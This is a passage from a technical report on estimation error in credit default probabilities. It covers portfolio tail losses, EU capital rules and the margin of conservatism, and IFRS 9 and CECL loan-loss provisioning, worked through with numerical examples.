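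Even partly shared errors matter. If the correlation between any two borrowers' errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the default rate is 1.8 points. Assuming a roughly normal distribution, the chance that the default rate exceeds 9% is just under 5%, so this lender could tolerate very little more correlation.

Some errors are shared across borrowers. A wrong coefficient in a scorecard affects everyone with the characteristic it measures, and a model trained only on approved loans may understate the risk of a whole class of applicants. Manuge gives the example of mortgages in a region that depends on oil. The model may include credit scores and incomes but omit this dependence, so if the oil industry contracts, many PDs will be too low at once. By contrast, a loan missing from one person's credit file mostly affects that person's PD. Thin files can cause both kinds of error, because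 the individual records are noisy and the model may be wrong about people with thin files in general.

Recessions add to the risk. With an asset correlation of 5%, a lender that knows its loans have a PD of 6% has a 13% chance of exceeding a 9% limit on its default rate. It would have to raise the limit to 11.2% to reduce that chance to 5%. If the loans instead share a PD of either 2% or 14%, and the lender doesn't know which, the chance of exceeding the 11.2% limit is 23%.

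The FSB recommends using stress tests to find out what could push an institution beyond its risk appetite. IACPM's *Concentration Limit Frameworks* (2024) reports that, at the banks surveyed, stress tests influence limits from board level down to credit portfolios. A lender can include a scenario in which its PDs are too low. This requires a plausible size for the shared error, but no new model.

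### How much PD error adds to extreme losses

Tarashev (2009), in *Measuring portfolio credit risk correctly*, calculated the loss that a loan portfolio has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year, taking into account both shared error and the economy. The portfolio is large, its loans are identical and follow the single-factor model, and nothing is recovered after a default. The investor knows that the model is right but has to estimate the PD and the asset correlation from past data.

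In Tarashev's main example, the investor has ten years of data on 200 borrowers a year and estimates a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 20%. If both estimates were exactly right, the 99.9% loss would be 14.55 per 100 lent. To allow for error, Tarashev drew possible correlations from the investor's posterior distribution. For each one, he re-estimated the PD, then drew a million combinations of a possible PD and a state of the economy. The 99.9% loss across all the draws was 18.48, or 27% higher.

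Uncertainty about the PD caused most of the increase, adding 3.17 on its own. Uncertainty about the correlation alone added 0.41. The remaining 0.35 arises because a higher correlation also implies a higher PD estimate from the same default data.

When only the PD is uncertain, there is a formula for the result. If the investor's belief about the default threshold $\Phi^{-1}(PD)$ is normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the 99.9% loss is

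$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + \sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With *σ* = 0, this is the usual formula for a known PD. Otherwise, the formula adds *σ*² to the asset correlation *ρ* under the square root, so a shared error in the PD acts much like extra correlation between borrowers.

The next table shows the 99.9% loss per 100 lent for different amounts of data, compared with 14.55 when the investor ignores estimation error.

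| Years of data | 50 borrowers a year | 200 borrowers a year | 1,000 borrowers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.65 | 22.75 | 21.55 |
| 10 | 20.40 | 18.48 | 17.77 |

As in the earlier calculations for rating grades, extra years of data help more than extra borrowers.

Data from good years can also mislead an investor. Companies that Moody's rated B had an average default rate of about 1% from 2003 to 2007, but 5% from 1990 to 2007. If the correlation were known, an investor who used only five years of data on 200 borrowers and had no other information about the PD would calculate a 99.9% loss of 20.96. Including the longer record for B-rated companies would raise this figure to 23.70. For companies rated BB, whose long-run average default rate of 0.98% was close to the 1% estimate, including the longer record would instead lower the figure to 17.80.

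Tarashev calls his results a lower bound because real portfolios contain different kinds of borrowers and because lenders' estimates are less efficient than the ones he assumed. The correlation would be especially hard to estimate for consumer loans. He assumes the investor can observe the value of the borrowers' assets every month, which is possible for listed companies but not for households. In his example, even the best unbiased estimate of a 20% correlation would have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points if it were based on defaults alone.

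However, a 99.9% loss is much more extreme than the board's one-in-twenty limit. If the mean PD is 1% and the correlation is known to be 20%, a standard error of 0.47 points (about what Tarashev's ten years of data allow) raises the formula's estimate of the loss exceeded one year in twenty only from about 3.8 to 3.9 per 100. In the earlier example, shared error breaks the board's limit because it is far larger, almost as large as the mean PD. Shared error is most likely to matter for new products, new types of customer and lenders with short histories.

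### What caution costs

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans of €10,000. Half are like borrower A, with a PD known to be 6%. The other half have thin files and share one unknown PD, which is again 2% with a probability of two thirds and 14% otherwise. Every loan has an expected profit of €110. The lender could approve everyone whose mean PD is below the 7.7% cut-off, or only those whose error bar has its upper end below the cut-off. It could also cap the number of thin-file loans, or start with a small number and expand later. The table shows the first-year results, assuming that defaults are independent given the PD.

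| Rule | Loans made | Expected profit | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Chance of a default rate above 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the mean PD | 10,000 | €1,100,000 | 0 | 33% |
| Cut-off on the upper end | 5,000 | €550,000 | 4,700 | almost 0 |
| Cap of 2,500 thin-file loans | 7,500 | €825,000 | 2,350 | just under 5% |
| Start with 500 thin-file loans | 5,500 | €605,000 | 4,230 | almost 0 |

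A cut-off on the upper end of the error bar reduces expected profit by half and rejects every applicant with a thin file. The cap meets the board's limit while reducing expected profit by only a quarter.

The cut-off on the upper end also treats shared and individual errors alike. If each thin-file applicant's PD were independently either 2% or 14%, the lender could approve all 10,000 applicants and the default rate would have a standard deviation of just 0.24 points. The cut-off would still refuse 5,000 of them, which would barely reduce the portfolio's risk. The lender should base the cap on shared error only, and deal with individual errors by asking for documents or referring the application.

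In practice, an upper-end rule gives people with noisier files a stricter cut-off. In the earlier illustration based on Blattner and Nelson's noise ratio, keeping the upper end of the 95% interval below 7.7% requires a central PD of 1.9% or less for a minority applicant, compared with 3.3% for a non-minority applicant. These figures are illustrative, but the cut-offs will differ whenever one group's files are noisier.

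Combining several cautious assumptions can also greatly overstate the risk. Tarashev used the formula with a PD from the top 0.1% of the investor's beliefs and an economy from the worst 0.1% of years. With the correlation known, this gave a loss of 32.95 per 100, compared with the correct 99.9% loss of 17.72. The worst PD and the worst economy are very unlikely to occur together, so a board that adds a margin for each will refuse far more loans than its own limit requires.

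The rules also differ in what the lender learns. The first 500 thin-file loans work like the test loans described earlier. In the second year, the lender can approve all 5,000 thin-file applicants if their PD turns out to be 2%, for an expected profit of €1.85 million, and none if it is 14%. A lender that applies its cut-off to the upper end makes no thin-file loans, so these applicants can't build up a record with it, and unless it gets information elsewhere, it refuses the same kinds of people every year.

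A lender that starts with 500 thin-file loans instead of 2,500 gives up €220,000 of expected profit in the first year. But if the PD is 14%, its expected loss on those loans is €205,000 instead of about €1 million. Either number of loans is enough to tell a PD of 2% from one of 14%, so the smaller start is better for a lender that can't afford to lose about €1 million.

One year of lending may not show whether the PD is 5% or 8%, because a good year could keep defaults low in either case. The lender would then have to expand over several years and make sure that later applicants resemble the ones it started with.

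A lender can also stay within a cap by passing the extra loans to investors instead of turning borrowers away. According to SoFi's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the company made $10.7 billion of personal loans that quarter, $7.6 billion for its own balance sheet and $3.1 billion for third parties. Its chief executive said on the previous call that SoFi would not otherwise make the third-party loans, because of its capital ratios, the borrowers' credit profile or the growth of its balance sheet. SoFi keeps none of the credit risk on these loans and earns a fee instead of interest.

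SoFi is also starting its new small-business loans this way and may later keep some of them. It describes the first stage as a way to establish partners and doesn't mention uncertain PDs, but the arrangement could give it repayment records before it takes on any of the risk. Until then, investors bear any losses from shared error in the PDs.

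## How do bank capital rules allow for estimation error?

European capital rules require banks to allow for error in their PDs, even if the same banks price their loans on the mean alone. A bank with approved internal models estimates the PD, and often the LGD, and puts them into a formula that regulators have fixed. For each euro lent, the capital requirement is

$$K = LGD\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD)+\sqrt{\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)-PD\right]$$

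The term with Φ comes from the single-factor model and is the default rate that defaults should exceed in only one year in a thousand (the 99.9% level). The formula subtracts the PD because the bank has to cover its expected loss separately. The PD is a long-run average, while the LGD has to reflect a downturn. The rules set the asset correlation *ρ* at 15% for mortgages and at most 24% for most other loans. This version omits the maturity adjustment for company loans.

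Suppose a bank has €100 million of mortgages with a PD of 2% and an LGD of 20%. At the 99.9% level, the default rate is 17.6%, which would cost the bank €3.53 million. Of this, €0.4 million is expected loss, so the capital requirement is €3.13 million.

### Why unbiased estimates are not enough

In the earlier single-loan decision, profit was linear in the PD, so only the mean mattered. The capital formula is concave, so each extra percentage point of PD adds less capital than the one before. For the mortgages above, a PD of 1% requires €2.01 million, 2% requires €3.13 million and 3% requires €3.98 million. If the true PD is 2% and the bank is equally likely to estimate 1% or 3%, its estimate is unbiased, but its capital averages €2.99 million, about 4% too little.

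The effect on the bank's safety is larger than 4%. With an estimate of 1%, the bank prepares for a default rate of 11.0%, and the true chance of exceeding that rate is 0.85% a year. With an estimate of 3%, the chance of exceeding the rate it prepares for is 0.02%. The average of the two chances is 0.44%, more than four times the 0.1% that the formula is meant to allow.

Casellina and colleagues measured the effect on the average level with two million simulated histories. Each had 5,000 borrowers and five years of default rates, the shortest history that the rules accept. They set the asset correlation at 30%, above the rules' usual maximum, to make the estimates especially noisy. The table compares the true levels with the average estimates. The true 99.9% levels are this report's own calculations from the capital formula.

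| True PD | True 99% level | Average estimate | True 99.9% level | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 22.4% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 32.9% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| 10% | 49.6% | 47.4% | 68.8% | 65.9% |

The estimates are too low on average in every row. At the 99.9% level, the relative error is largest for the safest borrowers.

Whether this calls for extra capital depends on whether the 99.9% level already includes an allowance for estimation error. The Basel Committee said in 2005 that it had chosen such a high level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. If the real target is 99%, the formula already contains a large allowance. At a PD of 1%, the average estimate of the 99.9% level is nearly twice the true 99% level, so a further margin would count the same error twice. Casellina and colleagues also consider the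 reading that European regulators have made 99.9% the target itself, which would require an extra margin.

The averages make the built-in allowance look safer than it is for an individual bank. If the true PD is 1%, a bank whose five-year average was below 0.3% would be unprepared even for the true 99% level. This could easily happen because at a correlation of 30%, about half of all years have a default rate below 0.3%.

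### The margin of conservatism

Article 179(1)(f) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires European banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates. The margin must be related to the expected range of estimation errors, and it must be larger where data and methods are less satisfactory. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed standards for EU banks, explains how to do this in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017).

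A bank first has to correct any bias it can, in either direction, to reach a best estimate. It then adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains, in three categories:

- Category A covers deficiencies in data and methods, such as missing default dates, outdated ratings or a changed definition of default.
- Category B covers changes in lending standards, risk appetite, debt collection, the market or the law. If a lender starts to attract riskier applicants through a price-comparison website, the extra uncertainty belongs here.
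- Category C covers the general estimation error, which remains even if the data are clean and nothing has changed.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a bank must apply a new threshold for missed payments to old records, but it has only monthly balances and can't tell exactly when each borrower would have crossed the threshold. The bank can run the old and new definitions side by side for a while, calculate how many more or fewer defaults the new one produces, and correct its past default rates by that factor. If this raises the long-run average default rate from 1.8% to 2%, the best estimate is 2%. The correction factor is uncertain, so the bank also needs a category A margin, which it might base on a 90% confidence interval.

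Similarly, if the history has too few bad years, the bank must adjust the average default rate to reflect the likely range of good and bad years, and the need for that adjustment counts as a category A deficiency. The bank must have a plan to fix the problems behind its category A and B margins and can remove those margins once it has fixed them, but the category C margin must always be greater than zero.

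The margins apply to capital calculations, but the EBA lets banks use best estimates for internal purposes where that is more appropriate. For example, a bank can use a PD of 2.5% to calculate its capital and a PD of 2% to price the same loan.

### From yearly default rates to capital

Wosnitza (2026), in *Quantification of Margin of Conservatism Category C*, a discussion paper published by Germany's central bank, gives the standard calculation for a portfolio with many borrowers:

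$$MoC_C = \Phi^{-1}(\beta)\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly default rate, *T* is the number of years and *β* is the confidence level. For the mortgages above, *σ* is 2.2 percentage points, so with ten years of data the standard error of the long-run average is 0.69 points. The results are as follows.

| Confidence level | Margin | PD used for capital | 99.9% level | Capital |
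|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 2.00% | 17.6% | €3.13 million |
| 75% | 0.47 points | 2.47% | 20.2% | €3.55 million |
| 90% | 0.89 points | 2.89% | 22.3% | €3.89 million |
| 95% | 1.14 points | 3.14% | 23.6% | €4.08 million |

The 95% margin raises the PD by 57% but the capital by only 31%, again because the formula is concave. At 95% confidence, the capital requirement would fall from €4.42 million with five years of data to €3.83 million with twenty.

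The bank then adds up the margins for the three categories. Margins of 0.20 points for A, 0.10 for B and 0.47 for C total 0.77 points, which brings the requirement to €3.80 million. The usual formula for combining independent errors (the square root of the sum of squares) would give only 0.52 points. The EBA rejected the assumption of independence because correcting a data problem can also change the general estimation error. It chose a sum to keep banks' methods simple and comparable.

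### Which confidence level?

The rules don't prescribe a confidence level. In the table, two banks with identical loans and data could have capital requirements of €3.55 million and €4.08 million, a difference of 15%, just because one chose 75% and the other 95%. A bank that read the guidelines literally could choose 51%, since its margin would still be greater than zero. This freedom is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' stated aim of reducing differences in capital that don't reflect differences in risk. But the EBA deliberately avoided a fixed formula, partly because one based on statistical variance might produce disproportionate margins for portfolios with few defaults.

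Casellina and colleagues propose deriving the confidence level, *β*, instead of choosing it. They replace the average default rate in the capital formula with the upper end of a confidence interval. Then they use simulation to find the *β* at which next year's default rate exceeds the resulting 99.9% level exactly once in a thousand years, allowing for the error in the estimate.

The confidence level for the upper bound on the PD varies a great deal. With five years of data and a correlation of 30%, it is 97% for a PD of 1% and 90% for a PD of 5%. It falls as the history gets longer and rises with the correlation. For 13 years of Italian household data, it is about 75% (the paper's text and table differ slightly). Using that bound raises the PD from 1.44% to 1.74% and the 99.9% level of the default rate from 14.2% to 16.1%, so capital increases by about 13%. A conventional 95% bound would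 have increased it by about 30%.

The result is similar for the mortgages with ten years of data. Under a rough normal approximation, the default rate would exceed the estimated 99.9% level about 0.2% of the time without a margin and about 0.1% of the time with a margin at the 75% level. A margin at the 95% level would therefore be much larger than needed to meet the 99.9% target.

The right *β* depends on the true PD, but the bank has only an estimate of it, and more simulation can't remove this weakness. Casellina and colleagues also treat the asset correlation as known. That is reasonable for the capital formula, where the rules set the correlation, but much less so for the margin.

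### What the ECB expects

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, publishes its expectations in a guide to internal models. The version in force is 4.1, from June 2026, according to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy. This one-off update removed the material on credit conversion factors, which banks use to predict how much of their credit lines borrowers will have drawn when they default. The text on PDs from the July 2025 revision should therefore still apply.

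Under that text, a bank needs at least five years of default data, and enough yearly default rates to measure how they move with the economy. Zanders, another consultancy, explains that a history without these automatically counts as unrepresentative, so the bank has to make an adjustment and add a margin.

The ECB reorganised the guide in July 2025, so paragraph numbers in earlier work may no longer match. Wosnitza, writing in August 2026, still uses the February 2024 numbering. Paragraph 210(a), which he cites, sets out three expectations for category C: banks should normally calculate the margin for each rating grade, the margin should be larger when the history is shorter, and it should be smaller when the grade has more observations.

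The rules may become simpler. Iason (2026) includes a "simplified approach" to the margin in its summary of the EBA's work on simplifying the capital framework.

### Does the number of borrowers matter?

The formula that Casellina and colleagues use conflicts with the expectation about observations because it doesn't include the number of borrowers. The capital formula assumes a portfolio so large that only the economy makes its default rate vary, and they reason that a margin derived from the same model should assume this too. They acknowledge that a real portfolio may be too small for the assumption to hold.

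Wosnitza's earlier estimator includes the number of borrowers, in line with the supervisors' view. This matters mainly for grades with few borrowers. For a grade with a PD of 2%, 50 borrowers a year and ten years of data, it raises the standard error from 0.69 to 0.93 percentage points. At the 75% confidence level, the margin rises from 0.47 to 0.63 percentage points.

Even then, the capital for the grade rises by only about 4%, or 7% at the 95% level. The choice of confidence level matters more. Supervisors still have good reason to insist that the margin depend on the number of borrowers, because a formula that gives a grade with 50 borrowers the same margin as one with 50,000 doesn't reflect the range of errors that Article 179 refers to.

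### Counting the same months twelve times

Banks can calculate a one-year default rate once a year or start a new one-year window every month. Ten years of data contain ten separate one-year windows or 109 overlapping ones. Consecutive overlapping windows share eleven of their twelve months, so they are far from independent. A bank that treated them as independent would get a standard error of 0.21 points for the mortgages above instead of 0.69.

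Research on the margin had mostly dealt with separate years. Wosnitza derives an approximate variance for the average of *T* overlapping windows from the number of defaults in each month, *D*, and the number of borrowers, *N*:

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{12}{N}\right)^2\left(\mathrm{Var}(D_t)+2\sum_{\Delta=1}^{T}\mathrm{Cov}(D_t,D_{t-\Delta})\right)$$

If defaults in different months were unrelated, the covariances would be zero and the result for 120 windows would equal the variance of a yearly default rate divided by ten, so the extra windows add practically no information. Defaults usually rise and fall together over several months, which makes the covariances positive and the margin larger. The formula also accounts for the number of borrowers, because the monthly counts reflect individual luck as well as the economy.

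Wosnitza assumes that the number of borrowers stays constant, which he calls an important limitation. His default rate also counts people who take out a loan and default within the same window, although the official definition leaves them out. He expects counting them to overstate the variance unless these extra defaults tend to fall when the others rise.

Estimating the covariances is harder than it looks from the formula. If a bank measures them around the average of its own data and sums them over every possible lag, they cancel the variance almost exactly and the margin comes out near zero. The bank therefore has to stop at some maximum lag, and its choice affects the result.

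### Grades and segments

Many banks calculate their long-run average default rate for a whole calibration segment, a set of borrowers in several grades whose PDs the bank calibrates together. To turn a segment's margin into margins for its grades, Wosnitza scales it in proportion to each grade's PD:

$$PD_k \times\left(1+\frac{MoC}{\text{long-run average}}\right)$$

If a segment's average PD is 2% and its margin is 0.47 percentage points, every PD in the segment rises by about 23%. A grade at 0.5% moves to 0.62%, and one at 5% moves to 6.2%. The safest grades therefore get small margins, and the average PD across borrowers rises by exactly the segment's margin.

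If a bank instead calculates a separate margin for each grade, as the ECB expects, its total capital can change even though its loans haven't. The size of the margins depends largely on how the ratings respond to the economy. If the bank downgrades borrowers promptly in a recession, each grade's default rate stays fairly steady and its margin is small. The margins are large when borrowers keep their grades throughout the cycle, because each grade's default rate then rises and falls with the economy.

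Wosnitza derives a factor for scaling the grade margins so that total capital stays about the same as with a segment margin. Scaling a margin is equivalent to changing its confidence level. For example, if the factor were 0.7, a bank that used 90% for the segment would use about 82% for the grades. Banks can do this only because the rules don't prescribe a confidence level.

The adjustment prevents a technical choice from changing a bank's capital, but it also means that a supervisor who sees a level of 82% can't tell whether the grades' margins are adequate without knowing how the bank set the segment's margin. In December 2025, the EBA rejected a request to clarify whether the margin should depend on how ratings respond to the economy, saying its guidelines were already clear.

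### Correlations that come out too low

The yearly default rate varies more when borrowers' fortunes are more closely linked, so the margin depends heavily on the asset correlation. Wosnitza believes that banks may estimate this correlation themselves for the margin, instead of using the one in the capital formula, though he considers the question open. For consumer loans, banks usually have to estimate it from past default rates. They transform each year's rate with the inverse normal function, calculate the variance *V* of the results, and use

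$$\hat\rho=\frac{V}{1+V}$$

A variance of 0.176, for example, gives a correlation of 15%.

This estimator assumes a long history and borrowers who all have the same PD. Banks often have fewer than 30 years of data and combine several grades to get enough borrowers. Combining grades can make the estimated correlation too low. As an extreme example, suppose 2% of borrowers are certain to default each year and the other 98% are certain to repay. The default rate is then 2% every year, so the estimated correlation is zero, however closely the borrowers' finances are linked.

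Wosnitza simulated less extreme cases, each with 10,000 borrowers and 20 years of default rates. He varied the true correlation from 0 to 30%, the average PD from 0.5% to 8% and the AUC from 0.5 to 0.975, and ran each combination 100 times. The correlation estimates tended to be too low, and the underestimate grew with the true correlation and the AUC. A higher AUC means borrowers' PDs are more spread out, so if a bank pools its borrowers, it will underestimate the correlation more when its model ranks them well.

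Some banks try to compensate for the bias by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the correlation. With 20 years of data and an estimate of 10%, the upper end is 19% for a 95% interval and 24% for a 99% interval. In the simulations, neither level fully corrected the bias. Wosnitza proposes multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the true correlation to the average estimate in a matching simulation. But to pick that simulation, a bank needs to know the true correlation, or at least find one that would typically produce its estimate. The ratio also corrects only the average error, so a single bank's 20 years of data could still be misleading.

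If a bank estimated a correlation of 5% when the true value was 15%, its category C margin for a grade with a PD of 2% would be about half of what it should be. The bias from mixing borrowers probably matters less for the margin of a whole segment. A correlation estimated from the segment's default rates is too low for any one grade, but it roughly reproduces how much the segment's default rate has varied, and the segment's margin depends on that variation. A bank that multiplied the correlation by Wosnitza's factor and then treated all the segment's borrowers as if they had the same PD could set too large a margin.

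## How does the uncertainty enter loan-loss provisions?

Banks hold capital against unexpected losses and provisions against expected ones, and they deduct the provisions from profit before the losses happen. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard that most countries outside the US apply to loans, the provision is the expected credit loss. The bank calculates it from the PD, LGD and exposure, as in the expected-loss formula at the start. The number of years it covers depends on how the loan's risk has changed.

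A new loan normally starts in stage 1, where the bank provides only for 12-month expected credit losses. The standard's glossary, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Appendix A Defined terms*, defines these as the part of lifetime losses that results from defaults possible within the next 12 months. The figure includes the whole loss from such a default. IFRS Community's *Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)* points out that it is not the cash shortfall the bank expects during the year. If the loan's credit risk has increased significantly since the bank made it, the loan moves to stage 2 and the bank must provide for losses over its whole remaining life. Loans already in default are in stage 3, where the bank must also provide for lifetime losses.

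US lenders follow a different standard, Current Expected Credit Loss (CECL), which requires them to provide for expected lifetime losses from the day they make a loan. The table shows both kinds of provision, without discounting, for a €10,000 loan with an LGD of 60% and five years left, which the borrower repays all at once at the end.

| | PD of 1% a year | PD of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month expected loss | €60 | €120 |
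| Lifetime expected loss | €294 | €576 |

If the PD doubles, the CECL provision roughly doubles. If an IFRS 9 bank counts a doubling as a significant increase, its provision rises from €60 to €576, so an error in the PD can change the provision far more under IFRS 9.

### No margin for error

IFRS 9 requires the provision to reflect "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount", as quoted in a 2022 IFRS Interpretations Committee decision on rent concessions. The word "unbiased" rules out the margin of conservatism that banks add to their PDs for capital purposes, because that margin is meant to make the estimate too high.

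A bank that reuses a PD from its capital models therefore has to remove the margin first. Leaving in the margin of 0.77 percentage points would raise the 12-month provision on the previous section's €100 million of mortgages from €400,000 to €554,000. The bank would report too little profit now and too much later, when it released the excess provision.

Corrections for known bias should stay in the estimates. If a bank has raised its old default rates to match a new definition of default, removing that increase would make the provision too low. The bank also has to replace the long-run average PD with one that reflects current and forecast conditions, and the downturn LGD with an expected one. Tan notes that PDs under both IFRS 9 and CECL depend on economic scenarios.

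A bank sometimes can't calculate the expected loss correctly without knowing how uncertain the PD is. The objection that the average PD is enough therefore doesn't always hold, although all this seems to favour it, since an accountant wants the expected loss and the width of the error bar isn't part of that.

The earlier grade had 500 borrowers and no defaults, but the bank can't use a PD of zero because the standard requires it to allow for the possibility of a loss, even a very unlikely one. The 95% upper bound of 0.6% is too cautious, so Tasche's Bayesian mean of 0.2% fits the requirement best. On €100 million of loans with an LGD of 40%, the provision would be zero with a PD of zero, €80,000 with the Bayesian mean and €240,000 with the upper bound.

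Lifetime losses provide a less obvious case. Suppose the yearly PDs of borrower A (6%) and borrower B (either 2% or 14%) stay the same for five years. A's chance of defaulting at some point is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6%. B's is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.98^5+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.86^5\right) = 24.1\%$$

B's chance is lower because if B survives the early years, it was probably the 2% kind. On the €10,000 loan, the lifetime provision should be about €1,597 for A and €1,443 for B, although their 12-month provisions are identical. A bank that uses the same 6% in its lifetime formula for both will provide about 11% too much for B.

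### Averaging over economic scenarios

The same problem arises on a larger scale with the economy. Suppose the bank considers three scenarios for its €100 million of mortgages. Three extra percentage points of unemployment add 0.9 to the log-odds of default. House prices fall as unemployment rises, so the bank also recovers less from each default.

| Scenario | Weight | Unemployment | PD | LGD | Expected loss |
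|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25% | 3% | 0.82% | 10% | €82,000 |
| Central | 50% | 6% | 2.00% | 20% | €400,000 |
| Bad | 25% | 9% | 4.78% | 30% | €1,434,000 |
| Weighted average | | 6% | 2.40% | 20% | €579,000 |

A bank that ran its model only on the central scenario would set aside €400,000. The weighted average provision is 45% higher, even though the average unemployment rate and the average LGD are the same as in the central scenario. About €80,000 of the difference comes from the PD, which rises more in the bad scenario than it falls in the good one. The other €99,000 or so arises because high PDs and high LGDs occur together.

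The provision depends heavily on the scenario weights, which the data do little to determine. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the good scenario to the bad one would raise the provision to €714,000. ESRB (2023), a letter from the body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system, notes that averaging losses over several scenarios is hard for banks that lack the relevant data or experience.

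Averaging too early across borrowers causes the same kind of error. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) criticises banks that account for new risks only through their effect on a country's GDP. A trade war might leave GDP unchanged but still push some exporters into insolvency. Suppose all of a bank's corporate borrowers started with a PD of 2%, and the trade war raised the log-odds of default by 0.9 for half of them and lowered the log-odds by 0.9 for the other half. The average PD would rise to 2.8%, but a model that used only GDP would leave it at 2%.

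### Loans that change stage by chance

To decide whether a loan belongs in stage 2, a bank compares the loan's current risk of default with its risk when the bank made the loan. Under the standard, the bank must presume that the risk has increased significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless it has evidence to the contrary. The standard doesn't set a threshold for a significant increase in PD. Suppose a bank treats a doubling as significant.

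Now take a loan whose true PD stays at 1%. The bank estimates the PD twice, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, or roughly 30%. The log of the ratio between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.42. The loan moves to stage 2 if this log exceeds ln 2, so

$$P(\text{moved}) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}}\right) = 5.1\%$$

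About one in twenty unchanged loans therefore moves to stage 2 because of noise alone. For the five-year loans above, raising the provision from €60 to €294 on 5.1% of them would increase the bank's total provision by about 20%. The true effect would be larger, because loans tend to move when their latest estimated PD is too high. The loans that moved would have an average estimated PD of about 1.6%.

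Most of these moves wouldn't last, because IFRS 9 requires lenders to return a loan to 12-month losses once the increase in its credit risk is no longer significant. If the next estimate had a new, independent error, about three quarters of the moved loans would go back at the next reporting date and others would take their place.

A higher trigger reduces the number of false moves, as the next table shows for loans whose PD hasn't changed.

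| Error in each estimate | Moved if the trigger is a doubling | Moved if the trigger is a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | below 0.01% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 6% |

A higher trigger makes the bank miss more loans that really have deteriorated. With 30% errors, a loan whose PD has risen from 1% to 3% has an 83% chance of reaching stage 2 if the trigger is a doubling, but only a 50% chance if it is a tripling. The provisions for the missed loans are too small.

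The 5% figure assumes the two errors are independent, and in practice they often won't be. If the model lacks some fact about the borrower, it will probably make much the same error at both dates, and the error will cancel in the ratio. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, only about 0.01% of unchanged loans would move. The relevant error bar is therefore the one around the *change* in PD. A bank could estimate it with the bootstrap by calculating the ratio for the same loan in every round, although this leaves out random errors in the borrower's own data.

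Many loans can also share the same error. An error of 30% is typical when a grade's default probability is estimated from about 11 defaults. That error would apply to every borrower in the grade, so there would be a 5% chance of the entire grade moving.

Supervisors have mostly worried about the opposite mistake, leaving loans in stage 1 for too long. The ECB found that many banks use specific data on new risks to calculate expected losses but ignore the same data when they assign loans to stages. Management Solutions, summarising a monitoring report by the EBA, reports a continued lack of collective assessment. In a collective assessment, a bank moves the loans of a whole group of exposed borrowers to a later stage without waiting for signs of trouble from each one.

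CECL avoids the whole problem, since it has no stages for a loan to move between.

### How far a different model would move the total

The error bar on a bank's total provision, like the one on a loan book's default rate, depends mainly on the error shared across loans. For 10,000 similar loans with a total provision of €10 million and a 30% error in each PD, the 95% range is about €60,000 either way if the errors are independent, but about €1.9 million either way if they have a correlation of 0.1.

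The choice of model is one source of shared error. Breeden and Dobrinov measured it in *Quantifying Model Selection Risk* (2021) for a US lender with about $20 billion in assets, using three portfolios: construction loans, mortgages, and loans on commercial property that the owner doesn't occupy. Defaults were scarce, with three to six a quarter among about 1,500 accounts in the larger commercial portfolios and about 18 a quarter among 4,000 in the larger consumer ones. The data ran from late 2006 to the end of 2019 and included only one recession.

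The models were logistic regressions that predicted each quarter's default rate from economic conditions such as unemployment. Breeden and Dobrinov fitted hundreds of candidates per portfolio and kept those that met four conditions:

- every coefficient was statistically significant;
- every coefficient had a sign that made business sense;
- the economic factors didn't overlap too much;
- predicted losses were higher in a severe scenario than in a baseline one.

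They then compared the best-fitting model, the next 30 models in the ranking, and a combination of two models that the lender's managers preferred. For each, they drew 10,000 random errors for every quarter and calculated the resulting lifetime PDs. The baseline results for two of the portfolios are below.

| Model | Construction: forecast | Construction: 95% range | Mortgages: forecast | Mortgages: 95% range |
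|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 3.3% | 2.7% to 5.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% to 4.0% |
| Managers' choice | 2.5% | 2.0% to 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% to 5.4% |
| Next 30 | 3.4% | 2.8% to 6.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% to 3.8% |

For mortgages, the managers' models gave a lifetime PD more than 50% higher than the best-fitting model's. With an LGD of 20%, reserves on $1 billion of loans would be $5.6 million instead of $3.6 million. No model was consistently the most cautious. The managers' models gave the lowest forecast for construction loans and the highest for mortgages. Across the three portfolios, the gap between the highest and lowest median was 30% to 39% of the average median in the baseline scenario, but only 8% to 15% in the severe one.

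The closer agreement in the severe scenario is not very reassuring, because all the models' data on bad times came from the same recession, and their predictions could all be wrong about the next one.

Breeden and Dobrinov also found that the range around one model was about as wide as the spread between models, so a lender might be able to roughly gauge its model-selection risk without building the alternatives. But the range can miss an alternative model's forecast. The range around the managers' mortgage forecast started at 2.5%, which left out the best-fitting model's forecast of 1.8%.

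They also found that the original forecasts were 16% to 22% below the medians of the simulated distributions, and they recommend adding the difference to the reserve. This finding needs more caution, because the simulated errors include the scatter of actual default rates around the model's predictions. With four or five defaults a quarter, chance alone would give the log of the default rate a standard deviation of about 0.47, and adding errors of that size to the log-odds raises the average PD by about 12%. A logistic regression already matches the average default rate in its training data, so this part of the increase doesn't correct any bias. It would act as a margin of conservatism, which an "unbiased" estimate can't include.

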